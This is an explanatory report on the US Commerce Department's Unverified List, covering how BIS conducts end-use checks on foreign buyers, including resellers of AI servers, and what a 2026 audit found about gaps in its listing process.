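# The US Unverified List and chip buyers who cannot be checked

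## What the Unverified List is and how it came about

The Unverified List (UVL) is a public list of foreign companies and other parties whose legitimacy the US government tried but failed to confirm. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, has kept the list since June 2002. Suppliers may still sell to a listed party, but since 2014 they have had to take extra legal steps first.

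Suppose a trading company registered a few months ago orders a batch of AI servers. A US official goes to the address on the order and finds a locked office, and nobody answers the phone or replies to email. The company may have moved, or it may be a small, honest business with no staff on the premises. Somebody may also have set it up to take delivery of the servers and pass them to another buyer. The official has no evidence of an offense, but no good reason to trust the company either. BIS puts parties in that position on the UVL. A list of names is weak against a company that can dissolve and reappear under another name, and the UVL's value in the AI chip trade depends largely on how serious that weakness is.

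### Export rules and end-use checks

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology. The rules still apply after a product has left the United States. Sending a US chip from Malaysia to China is a "reexport", and selling it from one Malaysian company to another is an "in-country transfer". Both can require US permission, as the original export can.

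A shipment under the EAR can be lawful in three ways. The seller may hold a license, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. A license exception may apply, which is a standing permission to ship goods that would otherwise need an individual license. Or no license may be required, as is the case for many products and destinations. Which of these applies depends on the product, the destination, the buyer and the use. BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* explains that a sale to a restricted buyer can require a license even if the goods would otherwise ship without one. The restrictions generally apply even when the restricted party is only the purchaser or consignee, which matters for trading companies because they buy goods to pass them on.

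BIS uses end-use checks, which normally include a visit, to find out whether foreign parties are genuine and use US goods as declared. Officials make a pre-license check before BIS decides on a license application. After delivery, they make a post-shipment verification to see where the goods are and how the recipient is using them. The practice was routine well before the list existed. In the year before it began, Commerce Department agents made more than 1,000 checks in 86 countries, according to BIS's *The Commerce Department Advises Exporters of Unverified End-users* (2002).

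Officials want to establish the party's bona fides. The phrase ordinarily means good faith, but eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, the online text of the regulation, defines it more narrowly as "legitimacy and reliability relating to the end use and end user" of goods under the EAR. A company can therefore be real, staffed and solvent and still fail to establish its bona fides if it cannot show what became of the servers it bought. A front company, which buys goods in its own name for a hidden buyer who could not lawfully get them, may also have an office and staff to show a visitor, which makes it harder to judge than a company with an empty office.

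### Why AI chips go through intermediaries

The United States began controlling exports of advanced computing chips with a rule of October 7, 2022, which BIS revised a year later in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The controls cover chips classified under 3A090, computers and servers under 4A090, and some related items. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes their purpose as limiting the ability of companies headquartered in China to obtain the computing power for frontier AI models, both military and civilian. Sending these chips to China requires a license. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the policy for some of them from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, though BIS can still refuse a license.

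A Chinese company cannot avoid the license requirement for advanced chips by ordering through an openly owned foreign subsidiary. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports guidance of May 31, 2026, in which BIS confirmed that the requirement applies to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Chinese companies therefore have an incentive to buy through a company with no visible Chinese parent, in a country to which the chips can be sent more freely. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS has also required a license to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand since November 19, 2026, because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt.

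### A warning to exporters, 2002 to 2013

The list began with BIS's *List of Unverified Persons in Foreign Countries*, a notice dated June 14, 2002, with eleven names. In each case, US officials had been unable to carry out a pre-license check or a post-shipment verification for reasons outside the US government's control. Those reasons could include a lack of cooperation by the buyer or by the government of the country where the check was to take place.

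Nine of the eleven were in China, and judging by their names, most of these were not trading companies. They included the Power Test & Research Institute of Guangzhou, an aircraft manufacturer in Guizhou and the logging company of the Huabei Petroleum Administration Bureau. Such organizations are not usually hard to find, so the obstacle was more likely getting access to them. The other two were a communications firm in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, and an electronics firm in Dubai.

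A listing had little legal force. BIS told exporters in its questions and answers on the new list that a listing created no new licensing requirement. BIS treated it as a "red flag", which obliged an exporter to inquire until satisfied that the sale would not contribute to a prohibited weapons-proliferation activity or otherwise break the EAR. The exporter could then ship. An exporter who still had doubts was to drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS in a license application or a request for an advisory opinion. Kenneth Juster, then the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, presented the list as a way of sharing information that the government already held.

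A company that officials could find could get off the list by letting them inspect its facilities. BIS's *Rules Affecting the EAR* records that BIS removed S.B. Submarine Systems of Shanghai, one of the original eleven, in November 2002 after completing a post-shipment verification at its facilities.

In July 2004, BIS's *Addition of Persons to the Unverified List* (2004) extended the list to parties whose existence or authenticity the agency could not verify, and gave post-office boxes, drop shipment points and front companies as examples. Four of the names in the notice (Jetpower Industrial, Onion Enterprises, Litchfield and Lucktrade International) shared Room 311 of an office building in Kowloon, Hong Kong. Lucktrade was also listed at a Hong Kong post-office box, and a company with almost the same name was listed at one in Singapore. BIS therefore knew more than twenty years ago of cases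 where several names shared an address, but it still responded by warning exporters and leaving the decision to them.

BIS came to regard that as too weak for some cases. In August 2008 it widened the Entity List, the stricter list whose members can receive specified goods only under a license, which BIS often refuses. BIS's *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports* (2008) allowed it to list parties for activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. One of the five examples was preventing an end-use check by refusing access, giving false information or stalling until the check became useless.

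Some companies and other commenters had objected to the proposal. One argued that the UVL was already more than adequate because it obliged exporters to take extra care, and that new license requirements might lead foreign manufacturers to stop using American parts in their products. BIS replied that a UVL listing imposed no license requirement, so the agency could not examine transactions in advance. In response to another comment, it added that members of the public vary in their willingness and ability to detect violations. BIS seems to have had the stronger argument, since an exporter with a sale at stake is not an impartial judge of the customer and has no power to compel an inspection.

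The 2008 rule did little, however, about buyers whom inspectors simply could not find, and they would usually remain a red flag. An Entity List decision had to rest on "specific and articulable facts", and under the end-use-check example the party's own conduct had to be connected to the failure of the check. A license requirement was therefore possible for a buyer who demonstrably obstructed an inspector.

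### Legal duties from 2014

BIS addressed this gap in a final rule of December 19, 2013, BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2013), which took effect on January 21, 2014. The reason that mattered most was evidence. BIS described several ways in which a check can fail without yielding a case for the Entity List:

- Officials cannot find the party at the address on the export documents, and cannot reach it by telephone or email.
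- The host government does not answer a request for a check, or refuses to schedule one in a timely manner.
- The visit takes place, but the recipient cannot produce the goods or adequate proof of what happened to them.

In the first two situations, BIS may have no evidence linking the party's conduct to the failure. In the third, it has grounds for suspicion because the goods may have gone to a prohibited user, but it may not have enough information to show that the party is involved in anything that would justify adding it to the Entity List. BIS wanted the uncertainty itself to have some legal consequence.

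BIS also wanted to end the overlap between the UVL and the Entity List. Since 2008, an uncooperative company could be placed on either. BIS stopped adding parties to the UVL for their own lack of cooperation and left those cases to the Entity List. A host government's lack of cooperation remained a ground for a UVL listing.

A more practical reason came from exporters, who had complained that they did not know what to do with a red flag raised by the government itself. BIS had acknowledged the complaint when it proposed the change three months earlier, in the September version of *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2013). The new rule replaced an open-ended duty to inquire with definite steps. Exporters must file an electronic record of every export of goods to a listed party, however small, and may not use license exceptions. Where no license is required, they must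 first obtain a UVL statement, a signed declaration in which the listed party states the end use and agrees to future checks. BIS expected to see more of what listed parties were buying as a result of the first two measures. The statement would establish that the buyer knew the rules, which would help BIS act if the buyer broke them.

Under the 2002 notice, BIS could list a company merely because it was affiliated with one already on the list. Under the 2013 rule, BIS would instead open an end-use check on a transaction involving the affiliate, and could list the affiliate only if that check also failed. This is fairer to the affiliate, but in a network of trading companies it means BIS has to do a separate check on each sister company of a listed buyer before it can list that company.

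A drawback of the low threshold is that a company can be listed without having done anything wrong. A willing buyer whose government blocks the visit meets the criteria, as does a company that has vanished. BIS allowed for other ways to verify buyers in the first situation, such as a visit by the US exporter, at the listed party's request, to gather the missing information. This would help a real business with a committed supplier more than one whose supplier prefers to find another customer.

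BIS removed all 36 parties then on the list, then added 29 names to the empty list in June 2014 through its *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014). The same rule restored the requirement to file export records, which had dropped out of the regulations by mistake. BIS had designed the new system for a few dozen parties and predicted that they would account for only a small fraction of recorded exports. The section of the regulations that governs the list still had its December 2013 wording in August 2026, so BIS now regulates sales to buyers of AI servers with a text it wrote almost nine years before the first AI chip controls.

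### How the list differs from the Entity List

BIS puts a party on the UVL when it cannot tell whether the party is reliable. To add a party to the Entity List, it needs a positive reason for concern, which it still expresses as reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts. Nothing in the EAR expressly prevents a party from being on both lists at once, though BIS thought in 2008 that this would be unlikely.

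BIS manages the UVL by itself, while an interagency body, the End-User Review Committee, generally decides on changes to the Entity List. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. BIS can also add an address to the Entity List if it presents a high risk of diversion, and the license requirement then applies to every company that uses that address. A September 2025 rule extends the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it suspended until January 10, 2027.

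| | Unverified List | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for listing | BIS cannot verify the party's bona fides, because it could not satisfactorily complete an end-use check for reasons outside US government control | Reasonable cause to believe that the party is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy |
| Who decides | BIS; its Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement rules on requests for removal | The End-User Review Committee: Commerce (chair), State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury |
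| Effect | No license exceptions; a UVL statement before any shipment that needs no license; existing license requirements continue | A license for all goods specified in the entry, even those that would otherwise need none; almost no license exceptions |

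## How an end-use check is chosen and carried out

BIS can put a party on the UVL only after it has tried and failed to complete an end-use check, so the list covers only buyers that BIS decided to check. Most buyers are never checked. Companies made more than 32 million exports of dual-use items in 2021, according to Axelrod (2024), in *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*. His deputy, Kurland (2024), said in *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland* that BIS made just over 1,500 end-use checks in 2023, the most it had ever made in a year.

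### The five stages

In an audit of how BIS enforces its controls on Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) divides the work of an end-use check into targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting. Analysts called export compliance specialists choose the checks and keep the records. Export control officers, whom BIS posts abroad, make most of the visits.

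BIS issues a targeting strategy each year that gives priority to high-risk goods, emerging technologies and regions of concern. Specialists then search shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for transactions that fit. They do much of this by hand, with queries and spreadsheets, and a senior BIS official compared it to finding a needle in a haystack. One specialist told the auditors of searching shipments about 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Because some trading companies are short-lived, an officer who asks about a five-year-old shipment may find an empty office even if the buyer was honest.

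Once a supervisor approves a check, the specialist asks the exporter for the shipment's documents. These may include the license and its conditions, the electronic export record, the air waybill or bill of lading, the purchase order, the invoice, and a technical description or photographs of the goods. BIS does not require the specialist to obtain them, but an officer who arrives without them has little to compare with what the buyer says.

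In the scheduling stage, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the inspector arranges a date with the US embassy and the host government, so the buyer often knows a visit is coming. If no officer covers the country, BIS can send a special agent or a "Sentinel" team of two agents who normally work in the United States.

The inspection takes place at the shipment's final destination. *Export Controls*, a 2008 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, summarizes the instructions for a post-shipment verification. The inspector must physically examine the goods or the records of what happened to them, and confirm that they are at the stated facility and that the buyer is using them for the stated purpose. The inspector should also note evasive answers. In the 1990s BIS relied heavily on commercial staff at US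 embassies, and it did not always know whether anyone had visited the site. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Export Application Screen Process Could Benefit From Further Changes* (1997) found that the staff's reports did not consistently state this. Locally hired employees often did the checks, contrary to the agency's guidance.

After the check, the officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating. The specialist enters the results in BIS's case system and sends them to a supervisor, who makes the final decision. BIS guidance gives the specialist ten days to submit a favorable result and five days to submit any other, according to a second audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026), which covered exports to China and Hong Kong. In the last stage, reporting, the specialist acts on a bad result by adding the party to an internal watch list,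 opening an investigative lead or nominating the party for the UVL. The auditors found that specialists often missed these steps.

### What leads to each rating

A check ends in one of three ratings. The officer recommends "favorable" if the buyer is using the goods in full compliance with the license terms and US export rules. An "unfavorable" rating requires some indication of a violation, such as unauthorized use or diversion of the goods to another user or place. A check is rated "unverified" if the officer could not complete it, for example because the officer could not find the company, enter the premises or determine where the goods went, or because the buyer refused to cooperate.

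A buyer whose check is rated unverified does not necessarily go on the UVL. Officers give that rating both when a buyer obstructs the inspection, such as by turning them away, and when nobody can locate the buyer. Since the 2013 rule, BIS has used the Entity List for buyers who themselves fail to cooperate, so it has to separate the two groups before deciding what to do next.

Of 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 that BIS recorded as relating mainly to Russia or Belarus, officers and supervisors rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. BIS cited the nearly 20 percent of results that were not favorable as proof that its checks work. The figure is good evidence that specialists can pick out doubtful buyers, but weaker evidence about diversion as a whole, because BIS has no count of the diverted shipments that nobody selected for a check, and a buyer rated favorable may move the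 goods after the officer leaves. Most of the results that were not favorable were unverified, which left BIS with a doubt rather than an indication of a violation.

### Before or after delivery

Kenneth Juster said in a 2004 speech, reproduced in USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), that officials often need a pre-license visit when they doubt the substance of a buyer's business. A post-shipment visit instead concerns the goods.

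At the time of a pre-license check, BIS can still refuse the sale. But there are no goods to inspect yet, so the officer has to judge the company by its premises, staff and the plausibility of its plans. A well-prepared front company could pass. After delivery, the officer can look for particular machines, which is much harder to fake, but if the machines have gone to a prohibited user, the harm has already happened.

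BIS can make a later check a condition of a license, but it has not reliably carried out these checks. GAO counted 1,466 licenses for semiconductor equipment and materials for China in fiscal years 2002 through 2007. Of these, 903 carried such a condition, but checks on these goods remained limited. A March 2006 review by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, *U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls for China Need to Be Strengthened*, identified five licenses for China with the same condition for which BIS had not made the check.

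Buyers whose purchases need no license are harder to check in advance, because a pre-license check is part of reviewing a license application and these purchases have none. BIS can still check these buyers, since its yearly strategy covers both licensed and unlicensed shipments. Specialists usually find the transactions in records of past shipments. In Hong Kong, the 2006 reviewers found that BIS requested post-shipment verifications for goods that had needed no license.

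An earlier visit is possible. An officer could visit a repeat customer between shipments, and a seller with doubts can submit a license application, as BIS has advised since 2002, which gives BIS a reason to look at the buyer. Otherwise, the first check on a new buyer of unlicensed goods will almost always come after delivery. One practical benefit of the November 2026 license requirement is that BIS now has a reason to visit buyers in Malaysia and Singapore before any AI chips arrive, because most sellers must apply for a license first.

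### Visits in mainland China

Most governments welcome end-use checks because they want access to US goods, according to *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement* (Axelrod, 2022). China has treated them as requiring the state's permission. Before 2004, it restricted the number and scope of post-shipment verifications. In April of that year, Juster and a Chinese vice minister of commerce exchanged letters setting out an "end-use visit understanding", with stronger procedures for both kinds of check. By October, Juster said US teams were making visits on the agreed schedule without resistance and had found no diversions.

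According to GAO, the understanding is classified, and so is a January 2009 agreement on visits to "validated end-users", a group of trusted Chinese companies that could receive certain goods without individual licenses. The public therefore cannot see the official terms on how much notice BIS must give, who may attend and which rooms or records the hosts may withhold. Public documents do show how a visit comes about and who can stop it.

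The process starts with a form from the Chinese Ministry of Commerce, now called an End-User Statement. US rules require exporters to obtain one for certain licensed goods, mainly to make later checks possible. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls for the People's Republic of China* (2006), a proposed rule, would have extended the requirement to all licensed goods worth more than $5,000. It also kept an existing requirement for a certificate with every licensed computer, whatever its price. By 2008 the general threshold was $50,000. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* still tells US exporters that they must ask for the statement in some cases.

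BIS appears to need an End-User Statement to use the understanding. In 2008 it wanted to visit validated end-users, whose purchases required no license and therefore no statement, so it had to ask those companies to obtain one voluntarily. This requirement seriously limits checks on AI chips. A server that reaches Shenzhen without a license, through a trading company in a transit hub, will have no End-User Statement. BIS may know or suspect where the server is and still lack the usual basis for asking to see it.

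The ministry must also approve each visit. *House 90-Day Review Report*, the law firm Kelley Drye's summary of a December 2023 House Foreign Affairs Committee report, adds that a check in China must take place within 180 days, whereas officers elsewhere have up to five years after shipment. The committee wanted the Commerce Department to renegotiate these terms or restrict exports further. Its argument about the time limit seems strong, because a buyer who knows the limit also knows when the risk of a visit ends.

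In October 2007 the ministry prohibited Chinese entities from hosting foreign governments for export control interviews or investigations without its permission. There now seems to be a way to enforce this. According to a column by TIMEWELL, a Chinese reporting system introduced in 2026 lets people report companies that accept, or promise to accept, a foreign on-site verification without authorization. Even a company willing to be checked therefore needs the ministry to act, and the ministry can block a check by doing nothing. According to Kurland, China permitted no checks for more than two years before October 2022, when BIS began to penalize delay, and it permitted more than 130 in the following year.

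### Hong Kong and the transit hubs

The EAR treats Hong Kong as part of China, but in practice checks there have depended less on Beijing. BIS has its own officer in the city. It also approved 146 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which fell while the mainland was closed to its inspectors. Any that officers carried out in those months were presumably in Hong Kong.

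Finding the buyer is a more typical problem in Hong Kong. The Inspector General's office describes one company that did not respond to the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, although the shipping papers placed the final recipient there. BIS has also had difficulty choosing the right goods to check. The 2006 reviewers found that it was checking goods in Hong Kong that anyone could send on to China without a license, at the expense of goods that did need one. Even a perfect visit would have been of little use for the goods that needed no license.

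In January 2024, Singapore had one resident officer, the United Arab Emirates had one in Dubai, and Malaysia had none. A check in Kuala Lumpur or Johor therefore requires an officer from another post, most likely Singapore, or a Sentinel team from the United States. Johor is just across a causeway from Singapore, so the trip is short, but the Singapore officer would have to deal with two host governments and two large server markets.

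BIS has tightened its licensing rules for Singapore and Malaysia, but in July it issued a rule that gives the UAE more favorable treatment under the EAR, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Where that treatment means a seller no longer needs a license, BIS can no longer do a pre-license check, and the officer in Dubai has to rely on visits after delivery.

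### Officers, checks and money

In January 2024 BIS had 11 export control officers in nine places, and an analyst in Canada. Beijing and Frankfurt had two officers each, and Dubai, Helsinki, Hong Kong, Istanbul, New Delhi, Singapore and Taipei had one each. In 2004 Juster counted only five such posts worldwide, including one in New Delhi that was about to open.

BIS completed about 600 visits in fiscal 2004. Its case system held 2,988 checks for fiscal 2022 and 2023 together. In calendar 2023, it made just over 1,500 checks in more than 60 countries. The 11 officers made most of those visits, and other inspectors made the rest. If the officers had made them all, each would have done about 136 that year, or more than two a week, on top of travel, reports and meetings with local companies and officials. Axelrod said in December 2024 that BIS had carried out its highest number of checks ever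 in the previous two years, but he gave no later total.

The Inspector General's office published a yearly count of the post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong. Officers did not carry out all of them. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment verifications approved | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
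| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | about 10,300 |

These ratios make coverage look worse than it is. BIS objected to a similar comparison, saying that most US exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, pose no security risk. A more useful figure would be the share of high-risk shipments that BIS checks. Auditors recommended that BIS work out how many of these shipments it should select, but BIS declined, saying that a numerical target would encourage officers to rush.

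Staffing at home is also a constraint. BIS had about 150 enforcement agents and 40 analysts at the end of 2024. According to Miller & Chevalier, Congress gave BIS an additional $44 million for fiscal 2026 to enforce export controls and protect sensitive technologies, and BIS then began hiring, particularly agents and overseas officers. The Inspector General's office confirms that some of the new money is for export control officers, to fill gaps in important locations. Neither source gives the number hired or where they will be posted, so 11 remains the last published count of officers. For fiscal 2027, BIS has requested a further increase of $215 million, which would more than double the enforcement team.

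More officers should mean more visits, and possibly a resident officer in a place such as Malaysia. They would increase visits less in mainland China, where the number depends on the ministry's consent as well as on BIS's staff.

### A check on a buyer of AI servers

Suppose a trading company in Malaysia bought 40 AI servers in September 2026, each with eight advanced chips. The company had no Chinese parent, so the seller didn't need a license at the time. In December, a specialist noticed the shipment in the export records because the company was only five months old and had never bought a server before.

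The specialist asks the seller for the usual papers. For servers, it is also worth asking for a list of the serial numbers of all 40 machines and the 320 chip modules inside them. This list should come from the seller or the manufacturer, because a list from the buyer may just match whatever machines the buyer is able to show.

The officer would also want records from the buyer:

- the Malaysian import declaration and the delivery receipt, to confirm that the servers entered the country and who took them
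- bank records, to see whose money paid for them
- the lease or hosting contract for the site, along with recent electricity bills
- contracts with the customers who use the servers or, if the company has resold them, the invoices and delivery notes for each machine

At the site, the officer counts the servers and compares their labels with the seller's list. Labels are easy to copy, so the officer should also choose some of the machines, have them switched on, and use the management software to read the serial numbers stored in the chips. The building's power supply is also evidence. A server with eight advanced chips can draw around 10 kilowatts, so 40 of them in full use would need about 400 kilowatts, plus cooling. A small office with an ordinary electricity supply could store that many servers but not run them.

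If all 40 servers are there and the records match the declared use, the rating should be favorable. If the records show that the company sent 12 of them to a buyer in China without a license, it should be unfavorable. With a trading company, the most likely outcome is perhaps somewhere in between. The manager says that a local customer bought the 12 missing servers, produces one invoice without serial numbers, and cannot say where the servers are now. Unless something else points to diversion, the officer has to recommend "unverified". The obvious next step is to check the supposed customer, but that requires a new request and appointment, and that company may also have closed.

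A careful officer can prove that particular machines were in a particular room on the day of the visit, but it is harder to establish who is using them, because customers can rent computing power over the internet. A company in Beijing may be using a server in Johor, for example. To find this out, the officer would need customer contracts and access logs, and a dishonest operator could withhold or alter both.

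Notice gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. It could borrow similar servers from another data center for the day, or set up empty cases with copied labels. Checking the serial numbers in the chips against the seller's list should expose either trick if the officer checks enough machines and picks them without warning. If the buyer has removed chips from only four of the 40 servers, an officer who opens five at random has a little over a 40 percent chance of finding at least one with missing chips.

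Even a careful check cannot prevent the buyer from shipping the servers out the following week. Only a later visit would reveal that, preferably one made at short notice with the same list of serial numbers. In Malaysia, BIS could return at any time in the five years after shipment if the host government agreed, but each return visit takes time an officer could have spent on a buyer nobody has checked. In mainland China, the 180-day limit would probably rule out a second visit, so a buyer there could keep the servers in place for six months, pass the inspection and then move them.

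## How a party is put on the list and taken off

The Malaysian trading company in the last example could not say where 12 of its servers had gone, so the officer recommended an "unverified" rating. BIS may put such a company on the UVL, but it doesn't have to and often doesn't. Auditors examined one group of 94 unverified checks and found that only eight had led to a listing.

### The grounds for listing

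BIS can list any foreign party to a transaction under the EAR, including a purchaser, freight forwarder or end user, but only if a check on that party failed for a reason outside the US government's control. Section 744.15(c) (eCFR) gives three examples: the party cannot show what became of the goods, BIS cannot find or authenticate the party, or the host government prevents the check.

The Malaysian company falls under the first example. The second covers a buyer whose registered office turns out to be an empty room. The third covers a data center operator in Shanghai that is willing to show its servers to an American officer but can't because the Chinese ministry never schedules the visit. The examples are only illustrative, so BIS can list a party in other circumstances, presumably including a flood or war that keeps officers away from a site.

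The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not publish its ground for listing a particular party. Each entry in the list, *Supplement No. 6 to Part 744*, gives a name, the known addresses and a reference to the rule that added the party. In April 2025 the list had about 170 names, roughly 100 of them under China, which includes Hong Kong. They ranged from Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou to companies with a single room in a Kowloon industrial building. BIS presumably had no trouble finding a large university, but the entry does not explain what went wrong. A chip seller therefore cannot tell from the list whether a customer has lost track of some servers or its government simply did not cooperate with a check.

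Some listings result from simple mistakes. *Recent Unverified List UVL Designations in China and Elsewhere*, which the law firm Steptoe wrote after BIS added 50 names in April 2019, gives the example of an exporter who puts a customer's old address on a license application. BIS looks for the customer there, finds nobody and may list the customer. Steptoe advises foreign buyers to keep a website in English with their current address and any recent name changes, and to keep invoices and shipping records they can hand over on request. This is sensible advice for an honest company, but a front company could follow most of it too.

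### From an unverified rating to publication

Several people have to act before an unverified rating becomes a public listing, and the rules give them different amounts of freedom:

1. A supervisor approves the rating and closes the check in BIS's case system.
2. The export compliance specialist adds the parties to an internal watch list. BIS's targeting guidelines require this, and BIS officials say that it should happen within days.
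3. The specialist nominates the party for the UVL. The guidelines state that some circumstances could warrant a nomination, but they do not require one.
4. BIS decides whether to list the party. The regulation provides only that it "may" do so.
5. BIS publishes a rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and the name goes into the UVL and the Consolidated Screening List, which exporters use to check customers.

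Practice at the third step seems to have been unclear even inside BIS. Specialists described nomination to auditors as a regular step after an unverified check, but the written guidelines leave open whether to nominate a party.

The watch list is a much weaker measure than the UVL for a buyer whose purchases need no license. BIS uses it to scrutinize parties in license applications more closely, so it has no obvious effect when nobody applies for a license. Exporters also cannot see the list. If BIS had put the Malaysian company on it in early 2026, a seller of AI servers would have had no warning and no license application to file. A UVL listing would have shown up when the seller screened the company's name.

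### The May 2026 audit

The best evidence on how often BIS completes these steps is the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's audit of controls on Russia and Belarus, which ran from November 2023 to December 2025. The auditors had also planned to examine how BIS prosecutes violations, but they dropped that part because BIS had closed only seven of the 290 Russia and Belarus cases it opened in the period, too few to assess.

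The auditors reviewed 157 of the 676 Russia and Belarus checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023: all 38 with an unfavorable rating, all 94 with an unverified rating, and 25 favorable ones chosen by judgment. They also interviewed the eight specialists who had selected the checks, and their supervisors. Because the auditors reviewed every unverified check in the group, the figures on listing have no sampling error. The 25 favorable checks were too few and too subjectively chosen to support conclusions about the rest.

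None of the 29 unverified checks in fiscal 2022 led to a UVL listing. In fiscal 2023, eight of 65 did, or 12 percent. For another 19 checks, specialists told the auditors that they should have nominated the parties. Even if BIS had listed all of those, only 27 of the 94 checks over the two years would have led to listings, or 29 percent.

The auditors do not explain the outcome of the other 67. Some of these buyers may have obstructed the check, in which case the Entity List was the right place for them. In other cases, the specialist may have had a good reason to take no action. But the auditors recommended that BIS record a justification whenever staff do not carry out a recommended action, which suggests that the files often contained none.

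The watch list is a fairer test because adding the parties was required. The table shows the auditors' count of how long specialists took to add them after the check closed.

| Fiscal year | Unverified checks | On time | 60–180 days | 180–365 days | Over 365 days | Never added | Led to UVL listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 7 | 0 |
| 2023 | 65 | 22 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
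| Total | 94 | 26 | 20 | 10 | 23 | 15 | 8 |

Specialists met the standard in 26 cases, a little over a quarter. The longest delay was 706 days. Nineteen parties, separate from the 19 missed nominations, reached the watch list only after the auditors asked about them, which probably accounts for many of the delays of more than a year. BIS acknowledged the lapses and blamed the workload at the height of the new sanctions. But specialists did better in the second year, when they had more than twice as many unverified results to handle, so workload may not be the whole explanation.

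One of the missed nominations involved the company that turned out to have no premises in Hong Kong. The BIS officer recommended it for the UVL in writing, which seems plainly correct, since the regulation gives a party that cannot be found as an example. The specialist never made the nomination, and supervisors attributed this to staff turnover. The case is worrying because it required no difficult judgment, yet an exporter who screened the company's name against the UVL would have found nothing.

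BIS was better at following up on unfavorable checks. Its guidelines require an investigative lead, the first step toward a possible case, for each one, and specialists had created leads for 31 of the 38.

#### Missing records and weak targeting

The auditors also found that the case system lacked shipping documents or evidence from the visit for 111 of the 157 checks, or 71 percent. When asked, specialists could supply more documents for 79 of these. For seven, they could find nothing, not even the officer's trip report. Supervisors therefore sometimes approved a final rating without seeing photographs, emails or shipping papers that the officer had collected.

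Gaps in the records of failed checks make it harder both to add companies to the UVL and to remove them. A specialist needs the record of the failed check to nominate a company. If the company later asks BIS to remove it, BIS needs the same record to know which goods are still unaccounted for.

Other faults came earlier, when specialists chose which buyers to check. Most of the eight specialists gave no sign of using the guidelines that define a high-risk transaction, and one had not heard of them. Some looked into a buyer's history of violations, while others did not mention doing so consistently. None carried out a risk assessment for their region or recorded why they chose one shipment over another. The case system could not combine data from different sources or alert specialists to red flags. Some new specialists lacked the clearance to search certain export databases, so they worked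 from spreadsheets that colleagues had prepared.

The office had reported similar problems in a March 2020 audit, two years before the Russia controls. Specialists were already using different methods to choose checks, and some checks had stayed open for years because no supervisor had given a final rating. BIS agreed to write standard procedures, but the guides it produced covered data entry in the case system and had too little detail to help anyone find a high-risk shipment.

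#### The recommendations and BIS's reply

The auditors made six recommendations. BIS accepted four in its reply of March 24, 2026:

- Write policy and guidance for the whole process, including how to select checks, where to keep the evidence, and how to nominate parties consistently for the UVL and the Entity List.
- Train specialists and supervisors in the new procedures.
- Introduce a systematic way of selecting shipments, with red flags and reports on trends.
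- Make sure that supervisors confirm the follow-up actions before they close a check.

BIS rejected a proposed study of the cost of replacing manual work with automated tools, saying that it was already introducing such tools as funding allowed. The auditors counted this recommendation as implemented, which seems generous because the funding was not yet certain. But they asked BIS to reconsider the other recommendation it had rejected, on the number of high-risk shipments to check.

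The fourth item would help the UVL most, because it would stop staff from closing a check like the one in Hong Kong before someone had dealt with the officer's recommendation. BIS said it would keep working with the Commerce Department's technology office to program this into the case system. If the system keeps a check open until the specialist has either made the nomination or explained why not, the change could outlast the next wave of staff turnover. A written instruction alone probably would not, judging by the response to the 2020 audit.

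### How far the findings apply to chip buyers

The audit was not about AI chips, and some of its figures have little bearing on them. For example, 14 percent of the Russia and Belarus checks ended in an unverified rating, but specialists had chosen those buyers because of a suspected link to Russia. The rate among buyers of AI servers could be much higher or lower.

The findings about procedure apply better to chip buyers. BIS's guidelines and case system cover checks of all kinds, and the 2020 audit found similar weaknesses before the surge in Russia work. The later audit's examples of control updates emailed to specialists include the October 2022 rule on AI chips. The Russia work also involved similar trade. BIS was refusing licenses to send high-risk goods to Russia and Belarus, so specialists concentrated on goods that might reach those countries indirectly. Many of the buyers they were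 looking for would have been intermediaries in third countries, much like the companies that divert AI servers to China.

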